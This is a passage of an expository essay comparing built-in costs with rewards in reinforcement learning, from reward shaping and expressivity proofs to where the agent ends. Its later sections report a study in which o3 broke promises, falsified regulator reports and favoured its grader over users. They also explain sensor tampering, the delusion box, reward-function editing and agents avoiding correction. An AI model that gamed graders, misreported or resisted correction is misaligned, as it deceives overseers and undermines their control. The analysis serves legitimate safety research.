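and the last term can change the choice. Suppose that the drive starts at 10 and γ is 0.9. Plan A brings the drive to 0 and then lets it rise to 6, while plan B brings it to 5 and then 2. Plan A has the lower discounted sum of drives, 5.4 against 6.8, but plan B earns more discounted reward, 7.7 against 4.6. An agent with a short horizon therefore behaves differently depending on whether it counts the level or the change. Over an unlimited future the extra term shrinks to nothing, as long as the drive stays within bounds.

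The equivalence also holds in continuous time. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) defines reward as the rate at which the drive falls and derives the same relation, with −ln γ in place of 1 − γ. For a discount factor γ of 0.9, that is 0.105 instead of 0.1.

Drive reduction is closely related to a technique called reward shaping, in which a programmer adds rewards for progress to speed up learning. Careless shaping can change what the agent learns. If the programmer pays the vacuum for each metre it moves towards the dock and charges nothing for moving away, the robot can earn without limit by driving back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that an added reward preserves the optimal policy if it has the form

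γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(present state)

where Φ, the potential, is any function of the state. The vacuum then loses on the way out whatever it gained on the way in. They also showed that any other addition can make a bad policy look best in some environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by characterising all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

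With minus the drive as the potential, the drive-reduction reward splits into two parts:

D(t) − D(t+1) = −(1 − γ)·D(t+1) + [D(t) − γ·D(t+1)]

The bracketed term is a shaping reward, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The rest is an ordinary negated cost, scaled down by 1 − γ. As γ approaches 1, this cost shrinks to zero and leaves only the shaping reward, which explains why the undiscounted animal has no reason to hurry. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) also notes the connection with shaping.

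A bonus without this form can break the equivalence. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an animal that received a fixed bonus T, added to its usual reward, for eating very tasty food. The animal ate plain food until it reached its setpoint, but it settled above the setpoint when given tasty food with the same nutritional content. If the drive is the squared distance from the setpoint and each portion moves the body's internal state by K, the bonus has the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/(2K), so the animal still maximises reward but no longer minimises the original drive.

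Shaping by a potential still affects how an agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, this shaping has the same effect as giving the learner different initial estimates of how good each action is. A learner with better initial estimates may need fewer trials to find the same policy.

### Known and unknown costs

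LeCun's main argument for a real difference between cost and reward is that an agent can have access to its cost function but usually not to its reward function. In most reinforcement learning, he argues, the environment supplies the reward. The agent receives a number after an action but not the function that produced it, so it has to estimate by trial how the number would change if it acted slightly differently. LeCun's agent contains its cost as a differentiable function of the state, so he considers the design closer to optimal control than to reinforcement learning.

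Suppose that the cost of crossing the hall at speed v is (v − 3)², because a slow crossing delays charging and a fast one wastes power. At a speed of 1, an agent with the formula calculates a slope of 2(v − 3) = −4, so going faster would lower the cost. An agent without the formula can cross once at 0.9 and once at 1.1, observing costs of 4.41 and 3.61. It divides the change in cost, −0.8, by the change in speed, 0.2, and also gets −4. This method takes two runs per slope, so a plan with 100 adjustable speeds would take 200 runs, and more if the costs varied from run to run.

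The best speed is 3 in either case. The agent's ignorance affects how quickly it finds the best policy, but the environment and the cost determine which policy that is. In practice, a slow learner may run out of trials or settle on a policy that no small change improves.

To calculate the slope, the agent needs a world model as well as the cost function. The formula (v − 3)² combines how speed affects the robot's state with how bad that state is. A built-in cost supplies only how bad the state is, so the effect of speed has to come from a world model. LeCun's reactive mode doesn't use the world model, so the agent has to estimate the slope by trial even though it knows the cost.

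An agent can also have its exact reward function and still lack a useful gradient. Silver and colleagues cite AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, whose reward in Go is 0 until the final step and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. AlphaZero has the rules of the game, so it can compute which final positions win. But moves and results are discrete, so the reward provides no gradient for improving a move, and AlphaZero plans by tree search instead.

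Model-based reinforcement learning removes much of the remaining difference. The agent can record each state and the reward that followed, learn a function that predicts the reward, and search with that function or differentiate it. Murphy's chapter on these methods includes model-predictive control and JEPA. LeCun grants that model-based methods could need far fewer trials than model-free reinforcement learning.

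A built-in cost still has one advantage over a learned reward function, which may be wrong about states the agent has never visited. A robot vacuum that has never overheated has no data for learning a heat penalty, but a built-in penalty works as soon as the world model can predict heat.

Similar distinctions arise in models of animals. Yoshida and colleagues note that most earlier studies of drive-reduction rewards gave the agent no explicit model of its body or its surroundings. An agent that knew both fully, they write, would face an optimal control problem with the drive as the cost. They also describe an intermediate case in which the agent can predict its own hunger but doesn't know where the food is. The three cases share the same drive and differ only in what the agent knows.

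### Is reward enough?

LeCun's argument about unknown costs is a reply to Silver and colleagues, who hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception to identify good nuts, memory to find the ones it has stored, and social intelligence to mislead thieves about where its nuts are. It would need much the same abilities if it maximised its survival time or minimised pain, so the choice of reward may matter little for how intelligent an agent becomes. Silver and colleagues also conjecture that an agent which learns to maximise reward by trial and error, in a rich enough environment, would develop general intelligence.

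The hypothesis can accommodate LeCun's agent. Silver and colleagues treat minimising hunger as maximising a reward, which is the same change of sign. They count an agent's body as part of its environment, so a reward that depends on hunger can still come from outside the agent. Their definition of knowledge includes predictions of future observations, so a reward-maximising agent may contain a world model.

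LeCun's reply mainly addresses the method. A reward is one number per step, whereas a small 64 by 64 pixel colour image contains 12,288 numbers. If an agent trains its world model to predict what it will observe, observations train most of the agent's parameters and the reward plays a relatively minor role. LeCun concludes that reward is clearly not enough in that case.

Silver and colleagues claim that learning over long streams of experience is impossible without intermediate feedback from rewards. V-JEPA 2-AC learned its world model without rewards, so it is a counterexample if learning a world model counts, but not if learning means finding out which actions are good. The robot arm had no goal until an experimenter supplied one as a photograph.

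An agent trained only to maximise reward could in principle learn to predict because prediction helps it earn reward. LeCun's argument suggests that this would take a great many trials, but the conjecture sets no limit on their number. AlphaZero discovered new opening sequences in Go from a signal that records only wins and losses, which supports Silver and colleagues. But a computer can easily play many games of Go, whereas a robot's mistakes in a house can be expensive or dangerous. For robots that must learn from limited experience, LeCun has the stronger case, but it is a case for learning a world model from observations, which a reward-maximising agent can also do.

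Both sides assume a single number can guide the agent. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) challenge that assumption in *Scalar reward is not enough*, a reply to Silver and colleagues. LeCun's cost module also adds all its terms into one number, so turning reward into cost by changing its sign would not answer their objection.

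## Which goals a summed cost can express

In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward, a single number received at each step. Changing the sign turns rewards into costs, so if no reward can express a goal, no summed cost can either.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare a reward function to a sentence. The function's numbers correspond to the sentence's wording, and the ranking of policies they produce corresponds to its meaning. On this view, which goals rewards and costs can express depends on which policy rankings such numbers can produce.

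### One policy or a full ranking

A reward can nearly always express a goal that is just one desired policy. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that a designer can give +1 for the action the desired policy would take and −1 for any other. This works for every deterministic memoryless policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. The matching cost is 0 for the right action and 1 for a wrong one.

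Giving each wrong action a cost of 1 requires the designer to know the right action in every state already, which leaves the agent nothing to work out. This method also ranks imperfect policies badly. A robot vacuum that hesitates twice in the hall has a cost of 2, while one that takes a single wrong turn past the oven has a cost of 1, even if the wrong turn is the worse mistake. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, therefore ask for a reward that ranks all policies correctly. Training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the agent's behaviour depends on how the reward ranks the others.

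### Five conditions on preferences

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly which preferences a reward can express. They start from preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. One policy counts as at least as good as another if, from some point onwards, the histories it produces are always at least as good. A reward that depends only on the latest step can express such preferences if and only if they meet five conditions. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theory, developed in the 1940s.

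*Completeness* requires that, for every pair of gambles, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* requires that an agent who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of costs can represent those preferences, because A's cost would have to be lower than itself.

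*Independence* requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a limit on an expected total can break this condition. Suppose the vacuum must be as quick as possible while keeping its risk of overheating at or below 10%. The hall takes ten minutes and has no risk, while the oven route takes two minutes and has a 20% risk, so the hall is better. If a coin toss decides whether the vacuum goes at all, the oven route's overall risk falls to 10%, and its average time is one minute against five for the hall. The oven route is then better, a reversal that no expected summed cost can reproduce.

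The scope of the independence axiom is debatable. Some reinforcement learning algorithms add a bonus for choosing actions at random. This conflicts with the usual axiom, under which a random mix of two actions can't be better than both of them. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the axiom only to chance events in the environment, not to the agent's own randomness, and the bonus then follows from the axioms.

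*Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This rules out putting safety strictly first. Suppose a designer would accept no extra risk of fire to save battery. A cost function must still give fire a finite cost. If that cost is 1,000 and the route past the oven saves 1.1 in battery costs, the planner takes that route whenever the added probability of fire is below 0.11%. Raising the cost of fire to a million lowers the threshold but doesn't remove it. LeCun's guardrail terms have the same weakness, because his design adds them to the other costs.

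Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, prove that a strict safety-first goal needs two numbers, one for the probability of staying safe and one for everything else. The agent uses the second only to choose between options that tie on the first. Under fairly mild assumptions, one deterministic memoryless policy is then best from every starting state, which a limit on an expected total doesn't guarantee. But a robot with a learned world model would rarely predict exactly equal risks, so it might make an hour's detour to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of fire. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that goals with no room for trade-offs may be less common in practice.

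The fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call *temporal γ-indifference*, concerns time. Take two possible futures and put the same step in front of both. The difference in value between them must then shrink by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends only on the added step. An earlier step can make a later choice matter less, but it can't reverse which option is better. When all five conditions hold, the value of a step t followed by a history h is

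u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

Without the condition on time, a reward still exists, but it may depend on the agent's entire history. The preferences also determine the reward's zero point, which is consistent with the earlier finding that adding a constant can change which plan is best.

### When the past changes how much the future matters

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use a weaker condition on time, requiring only that the past never affects which of two futures is better. Together with the four classical conditions, this gives each step a reward and a multiplier on everything that follows, and the multiplier can be greater than 1.

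Suppose a delivery robot can pick up a glass bowl at no cost or a more distant cushion at a cost of 3, and bumps on the way matter ten times as much with the bowl. Fewer bumps are better with either load, so the preferences are memoryless. If the bumps on the route would cost 1 with the cushion, the totals are 10 for the bowl and 4 for the cushion, so the cushion is better. On a smoother route where they would cost 0.1, the totals are 1 and 3.1, so the bowl is better. A plain sum without multipliers can't express this, because the bumps would cost the same with either load and the robot would always pick the bowl.

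LeCun's planner uses a plain sum, but it could still handle this case if the state recorded what the robot was carrying. A bump while carrying the bowl would then be a different state from a bump while carrying the cushion.

### A task that needs memory

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple task that no reward on states and actions can express. In this task, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, but it may choose any direction.

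A smaller version shows why. Suppose the vacuum cleans two rooms in turn and can go round each one clockwise or anticlockwise. Its owner wants it to go in the same direction in both rooms and doesn't mind which. Let a and b be the costs of going clockwise and anticlockwise in the first room, and c and d the corresponding costs in the second.

| First room | Second room | Total cost | Acceptable? |
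|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwise | Clockwise | a + c | Yes |
| Anticlockwise | Anticlockwise | b + d | Yes |
| Clockwise | Anticlockwise | a + d | No |
| Anticlockwise | Clockwise | b + c | No |

The two acceptable totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable totals can't both be lower. If the two acceptable policies tie for best, all four tie. Discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks c and d by the same factor. The designer could make clockwise cleaning the only best policy, but that would settle a choice the owner left open. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to the condition on time, since the direction taken in the first room reverses which direction is better in the second.

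Tasks that no reward can express aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and tested whether a reward could make those policies best. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no such reward. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the less often a reward existed.

Adding memory to the state solves the two-room problem. If the state in the second room includes the direction the agent took in the first, the designer can assign a cost of 1 to a mismatch and 0 otherwise. Both acceptable policies then have a total cost of 0, and the other two have a total cost of 1. However, memory gives the agent more states to learn about. The two-room problem goes from two states to three, and remembering the first direction on the grid makes the number of states roughly four times as large.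 An agent that remembered every choice between two actions would face more than a million possible sequences after 20 steps.

Some goals need a running total because the best choice depends on how much reward the agent has already collected. For example, a designer might prefer a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5, and whether such a gamble is worth taking can depend on the total so far. Skalse and Abate prove that no reward on states and actions can reproduce the standard risk-averse utility functions when the discount factor is at least 0.5. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) handles goals that depend on the total by adding it to the state. The variance penalty that LeCun allows in his planner violates the independence axiom, so even with memory a summed cost can't rank every gamble the same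 way.

### One cost for every environment

A built-in cost has to work wherever the agent goes. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. Skalse and Abate give the practical example of requiring that an agent always be *able* to return to its starting point. In a known house, a designer can list the places from which a robot vacuum could never get back and penalise those, but the list would be wrong in another house.

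LeCun's intrinsic cost is fixed, so a robot's owner cannot rewrite it after moving house, as they could an external reward. Instead, the robot's state would have to include whether its dock is still reachable, and its world model would have to infer this in each new house.

### Costs on states alone

LeCun's intrinsic cost can also express fewer goals than the rewards in most of these results, because it depends only on the state, not the action. Suppose a robot can open a door by pushing it or by asking someone for help, and both lead to the same state. A cost on states can't favour asking over pushing. Even the method for encoding a single policy fails here, because it scores actions. The designer could fix this by including the latest action in the state.

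A cost that depends only on the current state and action cannot express the goal of keeping a promise. Suppose two robots are in identical kitchens at noon, and one promised to be there while the other promised to stay out. If both stay where they are, they take the same action in the same state, so they receive the same cost even though only one has kept its promise. To distinguish them, the cost must also depend on a record of what each robot promised.

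For some goals, the path does not matter. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh contrast chess, where only the result counts, with gymnastics, where the whole performance counts. They prove that when only the start and end matter, the value of a path is the difference between the values of those two states. Robot planners that score only the distance between their final predicted state and a photograph treat every task as if only the result counts.

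Fairness often depends on the sequence of events as well as the final result. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways to send 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. In one plan, country A receives 20,000 doses a month for two months, and then country B does. In the other, each receives 10,000 a month throughout. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses under both plans, so a cost on the final state can't distinguish them. If the state includes the doses each country has received so far, a monthly cost equal to the gap between those totals adds up to 80,000 for the first plan and 0 for the second. If the state includes only the current month's shipments, the first plan costs the same as sending everything to country A.

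Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, calculate how many combinations of such totals an agent may have to track. If three people each receive up to one unit per step, recording their totals to the nearest unit takes about a million combinations after 100 steps, and the number keeps growing. If the agent instead multiplies each old total by 0.9 before adding the new amount, no total exceeds 10, and about a thousand combinations are enough no matter how long the agent runs. In Kumar and Yeoh's experiments, agents learned fair policies with these discounted totals but failed with undiscounted ones over long periods. Discounting may suit a goal like sharing vaccines fairly, but it would suit keeping a promise poorly, because the agent's record of the promise would fade.

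### Incomparable values

A summed cost can't express incomplete preferences, even with memory. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) takes up the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of values that may be incomparable, such as happiness and justice. A stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Completeness, however, requires an overall comparison of every pair.

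Someone who can't choose between a career in law and one in music isn't necessarily indifferent between them. If they were, a small pay rise for lawyers should be enough to make them choose law, so if they still can't choose, they don't consider the two equal. Summed costs can't represent this, because any two totals are either equal or one is lower, and the slightest change to one of two equal totals breaks the tie.

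One reply is that the designer can complete the ordering. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh regard a goal such as a set of acceptable policies as an incomplete specification, which a designer can usually complete in more than one way. Abel, Dabney and colleagues offer a method that takes a partial ranking of policies in a known environment and finds a reward that respects it, if one exists. That reward completes the ordering by also ranking the pairs the designer left unranked.

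This reply is good enough for building an agent, since a robot at a junction has to go one way or the other. It is a weaker defence of Sutton's hypothesis, which is about everything people mean by goals. Two designers could agree on every judgement they are willing to make about happiness and justice, settle the remaining cases differently, and build agents that act differently when the two values conflict. The relative weight of happiness and justice would then come from the designers rather than from the values.

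In LeCun's design, the weights on the cost terms set these exchange rates. Skalse and Abate prove that if a single reward can express a goal defined by the totals of several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards can express it too. Combining LeCun's terms into a single cost with a more elaborate formula would therefore not let it express any more of these goals. But some reasonable ways of handling several values, such as judging each policy by its worst total, can't be reduced to a single cost.

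## Inside or outside the agent

Summed rewards have the same expressive limits as summed costs, so those limits give no reason to prefer either. LeCun distinguishes costs from rewards by whether the evaluation comes from inside or outside the agent. That matters less than whether the agent uses the evaluation to choose its actions, and whether the evaluation applies to the world itself or only to a measurement of it.

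### Drawing the line

Suppose a chip in the robot vacuum's casing reads the battery level and the heat sensor and outputs a number after each step. The learning program can't alter the chip. The owner would call the chip part of the robot, but in reinforcement learning it usually counts as part of the environment.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's rule is that anything the agent can't change at will belongs to its environment. A robot's motors and sensors are therefore outside the agent, as are an animal's muscles and skeleton. The reward is also outside, even when the body computes it, because it defines the agent's task. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its reward depends on its actions and still face a hard problem, much as someone can understand how a Rubik's cube works without being able to solve it.

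By this rule, LeCun's intrinsic cost is part of the environment, because the agent can't modify it. The agent's access to the cost function doesn't make it part of the agent, because access is a kind of knowledge and the rule depends on what the agent can modify.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, redrew the standard diagram of reinforcement learning to fit animals. In the standard version, a critic in the environment sends rewards to the agent. In theirs, an organism contains both the agent and an "internal environment", which includes the critic. Food is outside a rat, but the reward signal that follows eating comes from the rat's own brain. They conclude that all rewards are internal, so the distinction between internal and external rewards isn't useful.

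This critic is hard-wired, so it corresponds to LeCun's intrinsic cost, not to the trained component he calls the critic. Singh, Lewis and colleagues add in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that reward signals depend on conditions both inside and outside the body. For example, how rewarding food is depends on how full the animal is. Conversely, monkeys in a classic experiment worked for hours at mechanical puzzles with no external reward, but their interest still depended partly on the puzzles.

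A fixed cost can reproduce an external reward. For example, the robot's state could include the latest message from its owner's phone, and the cost could be 1 after the message "bad" and 0 otherwise. The owner then decides what to penalise, even though the function never changes and the robot can apply it to predicted states. LeCun's social term for praise is close to this.

Much of the contrast between intrinsic and external therefore depends on where one draws the agent's boundary. Wherever it is drawn, the two still differ in who can change the evaluation while the robot is running. The owner can start pressing the button for different reasons tomorrow, but can't rewrite a hard-wired heat penalty.

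### Learning from a signal and pursuing it

The statement that a reinforcement learning agent maximises reward can describe its training or its aims, and these can come apart. Take a simple learner that chooses between sweeping and waiting. It has a numerical preference for each action, and both start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. After each choice, the algorithm adds this amount to the chosen action's preference and subtracts it from the other's:

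α × (reward − average reward) × (1 − probability of the chosen action)

Suppose α is 0.1, the average reward so far is 0, and the robot sweeps and receives a reward of 1. The preferences become 0.05 and −0.05, and the probability of sweeping rises to about 0.525. The reward appears in the update but not in the rule that picks the next action. If the owner stops the training and disconnects the reward, the robot keeps sweeping as often as before.

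Alex Turner generalised this point in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward, and argues that training on reward won't usually produce one. One example is an AI that learns to put rubbish in a bin, with a person pressing a button to reward it. Training strengthens whatever led to the rubbish going in, such as recognising it and reaching for it. The AI may later work out that the button triggers the reward, but this gives it no motive to press the button, because training has never reinforced it for acting on thoughts about the button. An AI that had come to care about tidying would even have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the AI to press buttons instead of tidying.

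Turner argues that selecting for agents that earn a lot of reward need not produce agents that mainly aim at reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that mainly aim at fitness. Training also selects for anything that goes along with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as earning reward.

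That answer is weaker when an agent trains on many different tasks, because reward matters in all of them, while red objects may matter in one and sonnets in another. Turner acknowledges that, for this reason, a broad range of tasks might reinforce thinking about reward.

A note that Turner added in 2023 also limits the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without using a world model. *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A clear example is a planner that scores predicted futures by their predicted reward. Turner grants that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans to maximise its future reward, would take control of its reward signal, but doubts that real training produces anything like AIXI.

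LeCun's planner pursues its cost in just this sense. If an engineer doubles the vacuum's heat penalty, the next plan takes the new penalty into account without any further training. LeCun's reactive policy keeps its old habits until it learns from new plans. Whether an agent pursues an evaluation therefore depends on how it chooses actions, and both built-in costs and external rewards can play either role:

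| | Shapes the policy in training | Scores options during planning |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in cost | LeCun's reactive policy | LeCun's planner |
| External reward | Policy gradient agent | Planner with a learned reward model |

### Evidence from language models

Turner's argument is harder to apply to language models because they are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since accepted that this undermines one of the original arguments, that an agent wouldn't think about reward early enough for training to reinforce such thoughts.

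In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether models aim for whatever their grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training. As long as it rewards what the developers want, a model that seeks high scores behaves exactly like one that tries to do what the developers intend. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs about the grader.

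The researchers trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as blog posts and internal memos. One copy's documents said that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and that users prefer single ones, while the other copy's documents said the reverse. The researchers counted a model as reward-seeking if both copies then followed the grader's supposed preference. The documents gave the grader and users opposing preferences because, in early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the other parties shared it.

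To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version was trying to please. But the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The original model had also leaned towards the grader.

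The team then applied the method to four stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more strongly later in the run. Its choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, so it hadn't simply become more responsive to anyone's preferences.

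In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. This time the documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The model broke its promise at these rates:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
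|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model had broken its promise at about the same high rate before reading any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it mostly honest, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

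Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In one comparison of coding style, swapping the grader's supposed preference shifted the behaviour of the original gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points on average, and that of a version that had learned to cheat by 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were only 2 and 15 points, so the size of the effect varies widely between models.

These results show that reinforcement learning can make a model choose its actions by what it expects a grader to reward, but not that the model values reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues note that their measure can't distinguish a model that wants approval as an end from one that wants it as a means, for example to avoid modification. Breaking the promise also finished the task, so the test doesn't set reward against the task, which Turner's definition requires. One transcript the team selected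 comes closer to meeting that requirement. The user asked for an odd number, a block of data revealed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the late o3 model ignored the user's request.

A model's internal activity also provides evidence. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found representations of the grader in Claude Fable 5 even where the model's written reasoning didn't mention a grader. When researchers steered the model's internal activity away from those representations, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training, so the representations had been helping it earn reward.

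Turner now considers reward optimisers more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce one by itself. The evidence so far is consistent with that prediction, but it counts against the assumption that reward has little influence on a model's choices after training. A model that acts on its beliefs about the grader resembles a planner because it chooses using an expected evaluation. Unlike LeCun's planner, it relies on a learned belief about what earns a high score, and false documents can change that belief.

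### Cooling the room or covering the sensor

An agent can improve its evaluation by improving the world or by interfering with the measurement. Suppose the robot's cost is effort plus heat, and it is in a room with a heat of 10. Cooling the room takes an effort of 3 and lowers the heat to 0. Covering its heat sensor takes an effort of 1 and makes the sensor read 0, but the heat stays at 10. The robot's world model predicts all of this correctly.

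| What the cost function scores | Cool the room | Cover the sensor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted sensor reading | 3 + 0 = 3 | 1 + 0 = 1 | Cover |
| Predicted heat | 3 + 0 = 3 | 1 + 10 = 11 | Cool |
| Learned estimate of the state | 3 | Between 1 and 11 | Depends on the estimate |

When the robot covers its sensor, its world model still correctly predicts that the room will stay hot, but its cost function doesn't count the heat. Covering the sensor is a form of tampering, which means improving an evaluation by changing the sensor, signal or function that produces it, without changing what is being evaluated.

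Ring and Orseau studied an extreme version of this choice in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They gave theoretical agents a "delusion box", which an agent can program to replace its observations with anything it chooses. The reference entry *Delusion Box* notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky had already made a similar argument about AIXI and its reward channel.

A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it can set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It will do so once it is confident enough that the box exists. If r is the average reward it expects without using the box, Ring and Orseau show that it will use the box at the latest when the probability that the box exists exceeds

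1 / (2 − r)

For an agent that expects to average 0.5, this is about 67%.

Their goal-seeking agent is more relevant to LeCun's proposal because it has no external reward. A built-in function gives it a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached the goal. The agent still uses the box if the box can display those observations sooner than the agent could produce them by actually reaching the goal. A built-in function therefore doesn't prevent tampering if its only input is observations. The goal-seeking agent may even end up worse informed than the reinforcement learning agent, which can replace its reward and leave its other observations unchanged.

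Ring and Orseau also considered an agent that seeks correct predictions. It uses the box to show itself a predictable sequence. An agent that seeks knowledge has no reason to do this because it learns little from a display it programmed, so the best such agent won't use the box consistently. But seeking knowledge is too specialised an aim for a robot that has to cool a room.

### Scoring the modelled world

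*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes a remedy that works for ordinary goals. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, then applies its utility function to the states in that model. Hibbard compares this with his concern for his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness by that belief. Since he wants them to be happy, he has a reason to avoid anything that would give him a false picture of how they are.

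Because the agent can't be sure of the hidden state, Hibbard averages over the possibilities, weighting each by its probability given the agent's history. Suppose that after covering its sensor the robot would give a probability of p to a heat of 10 and 1 − p to a heat of 0. The expected cost of covering is

1 + 10p

so cooling, at 3, is the better choice whenever p is above 0.2. A covered sensor reads 0 in a hot room and in a cool one, so the reading is no evidence either way. A robot that was 95% sure the room was hot before it covered the sensor should still be 95% sure afterwards, which gives covering an expected cost of 10.5.

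The difficulty is that the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned the model. Hibbard suggests giving the agent specifications, such as text descriptions and images, to match against structures in the learned model. If the match fails, the agent has nothing to score. Hibbard shows that the approach avoids self-delusion in two simple examples but doesn't offer a general proof.

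### Changing the function

Covering the sensor leaves the cost function unchanged, but an agent might also be able to rewrite the function. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) treat these as separate problems, because scoring the right thing doesn't help if the agent can gain by changing how it is scored.

As a third option, the robot might be able to edit its own program, for an effort of 1, so that heat has a cost of zero. A robot that minimises the numbers its program will output later predicts a total of 1 for this option and makes the edit. A robot that scores the future with its present cost function predicts 1 + 10 = 11, because that function still counts the heat, so it cools the room instead.

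Everitt and colleagues call the second approach current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function, and suggest that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to propose it, in 2007. Let Θ[t] stand for the settings of the reward function at time t. At time k, a standard reinforcement learning agent maximises

R(S[k+1]; Θ[k+1]) + R(S[k+2]; Θ[k+2]) + …

whereas a current-RF agent maximises

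R(S[k+1]; Θ[k]) + R(S[k+2]; Θ[k]) + …

LeCun's planner applies its present cost function to every predicted state, so it would have no reason to edit that function even if it could. A reinforcement learning agent that knew its reward function could get the same protection by planning this way.

This protection can also lead an agent to avoid having its reward function corrected. Everitt and colleagues describe a grid on which an agent should gather diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Walking past a user corrects the mistake, and standing on certain squares flips the reward for rocks or diamonds between +1 and −1. A standard agent sets both rewards to +1 and gathers both. A current-RF agent that foresees how a correction would change its later actions avoids the user to protect its present function, and gathers rocks. A current-RF agent that plans as though its function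 would never change has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

These results rest on assumptions that could easily fail in a household. One is that the function's settings affect the world only through the agent's actions. Suppose the owner can see the robot vacuum's settings on a phone and opens more doors for it when its heat penalty is high. The robot then has a reason to raise the penalty, even though it scores the outcome with its current function. Everitt and colleagues accept that their assumptions often won't hold fully.

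Although LeCun's intrinsic cost terms never change, his critic can learn objectives from people, and an agent might try to influence what they teach it. Everitt and colleagues discuss two ways to remove this incentive. In one, the agent treats people's feedback as evidence about a fixed objective that it can't observe. If a robot vacuum blocked a doorway until its owner approved of its work, the approval would be poor evidence of what the owner wanted, so the vacuum would gain nothing by it. But the agent can't learn from experience how feedback relates to the objective, because it never observes the objective. The designer has to specify the relationship and may get it wrong.

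The other way is to ask what people would have taught the agent if it had followed a harmless policy, such as staying on its dock. This doesn't require a theory of how feedback relates to the objective, but the agent must predict what would have happened in a situation that never occurred. Both methods can also give the agent a reason to gather information in undesirable ways. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user about their preferences.

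### When the state is learned

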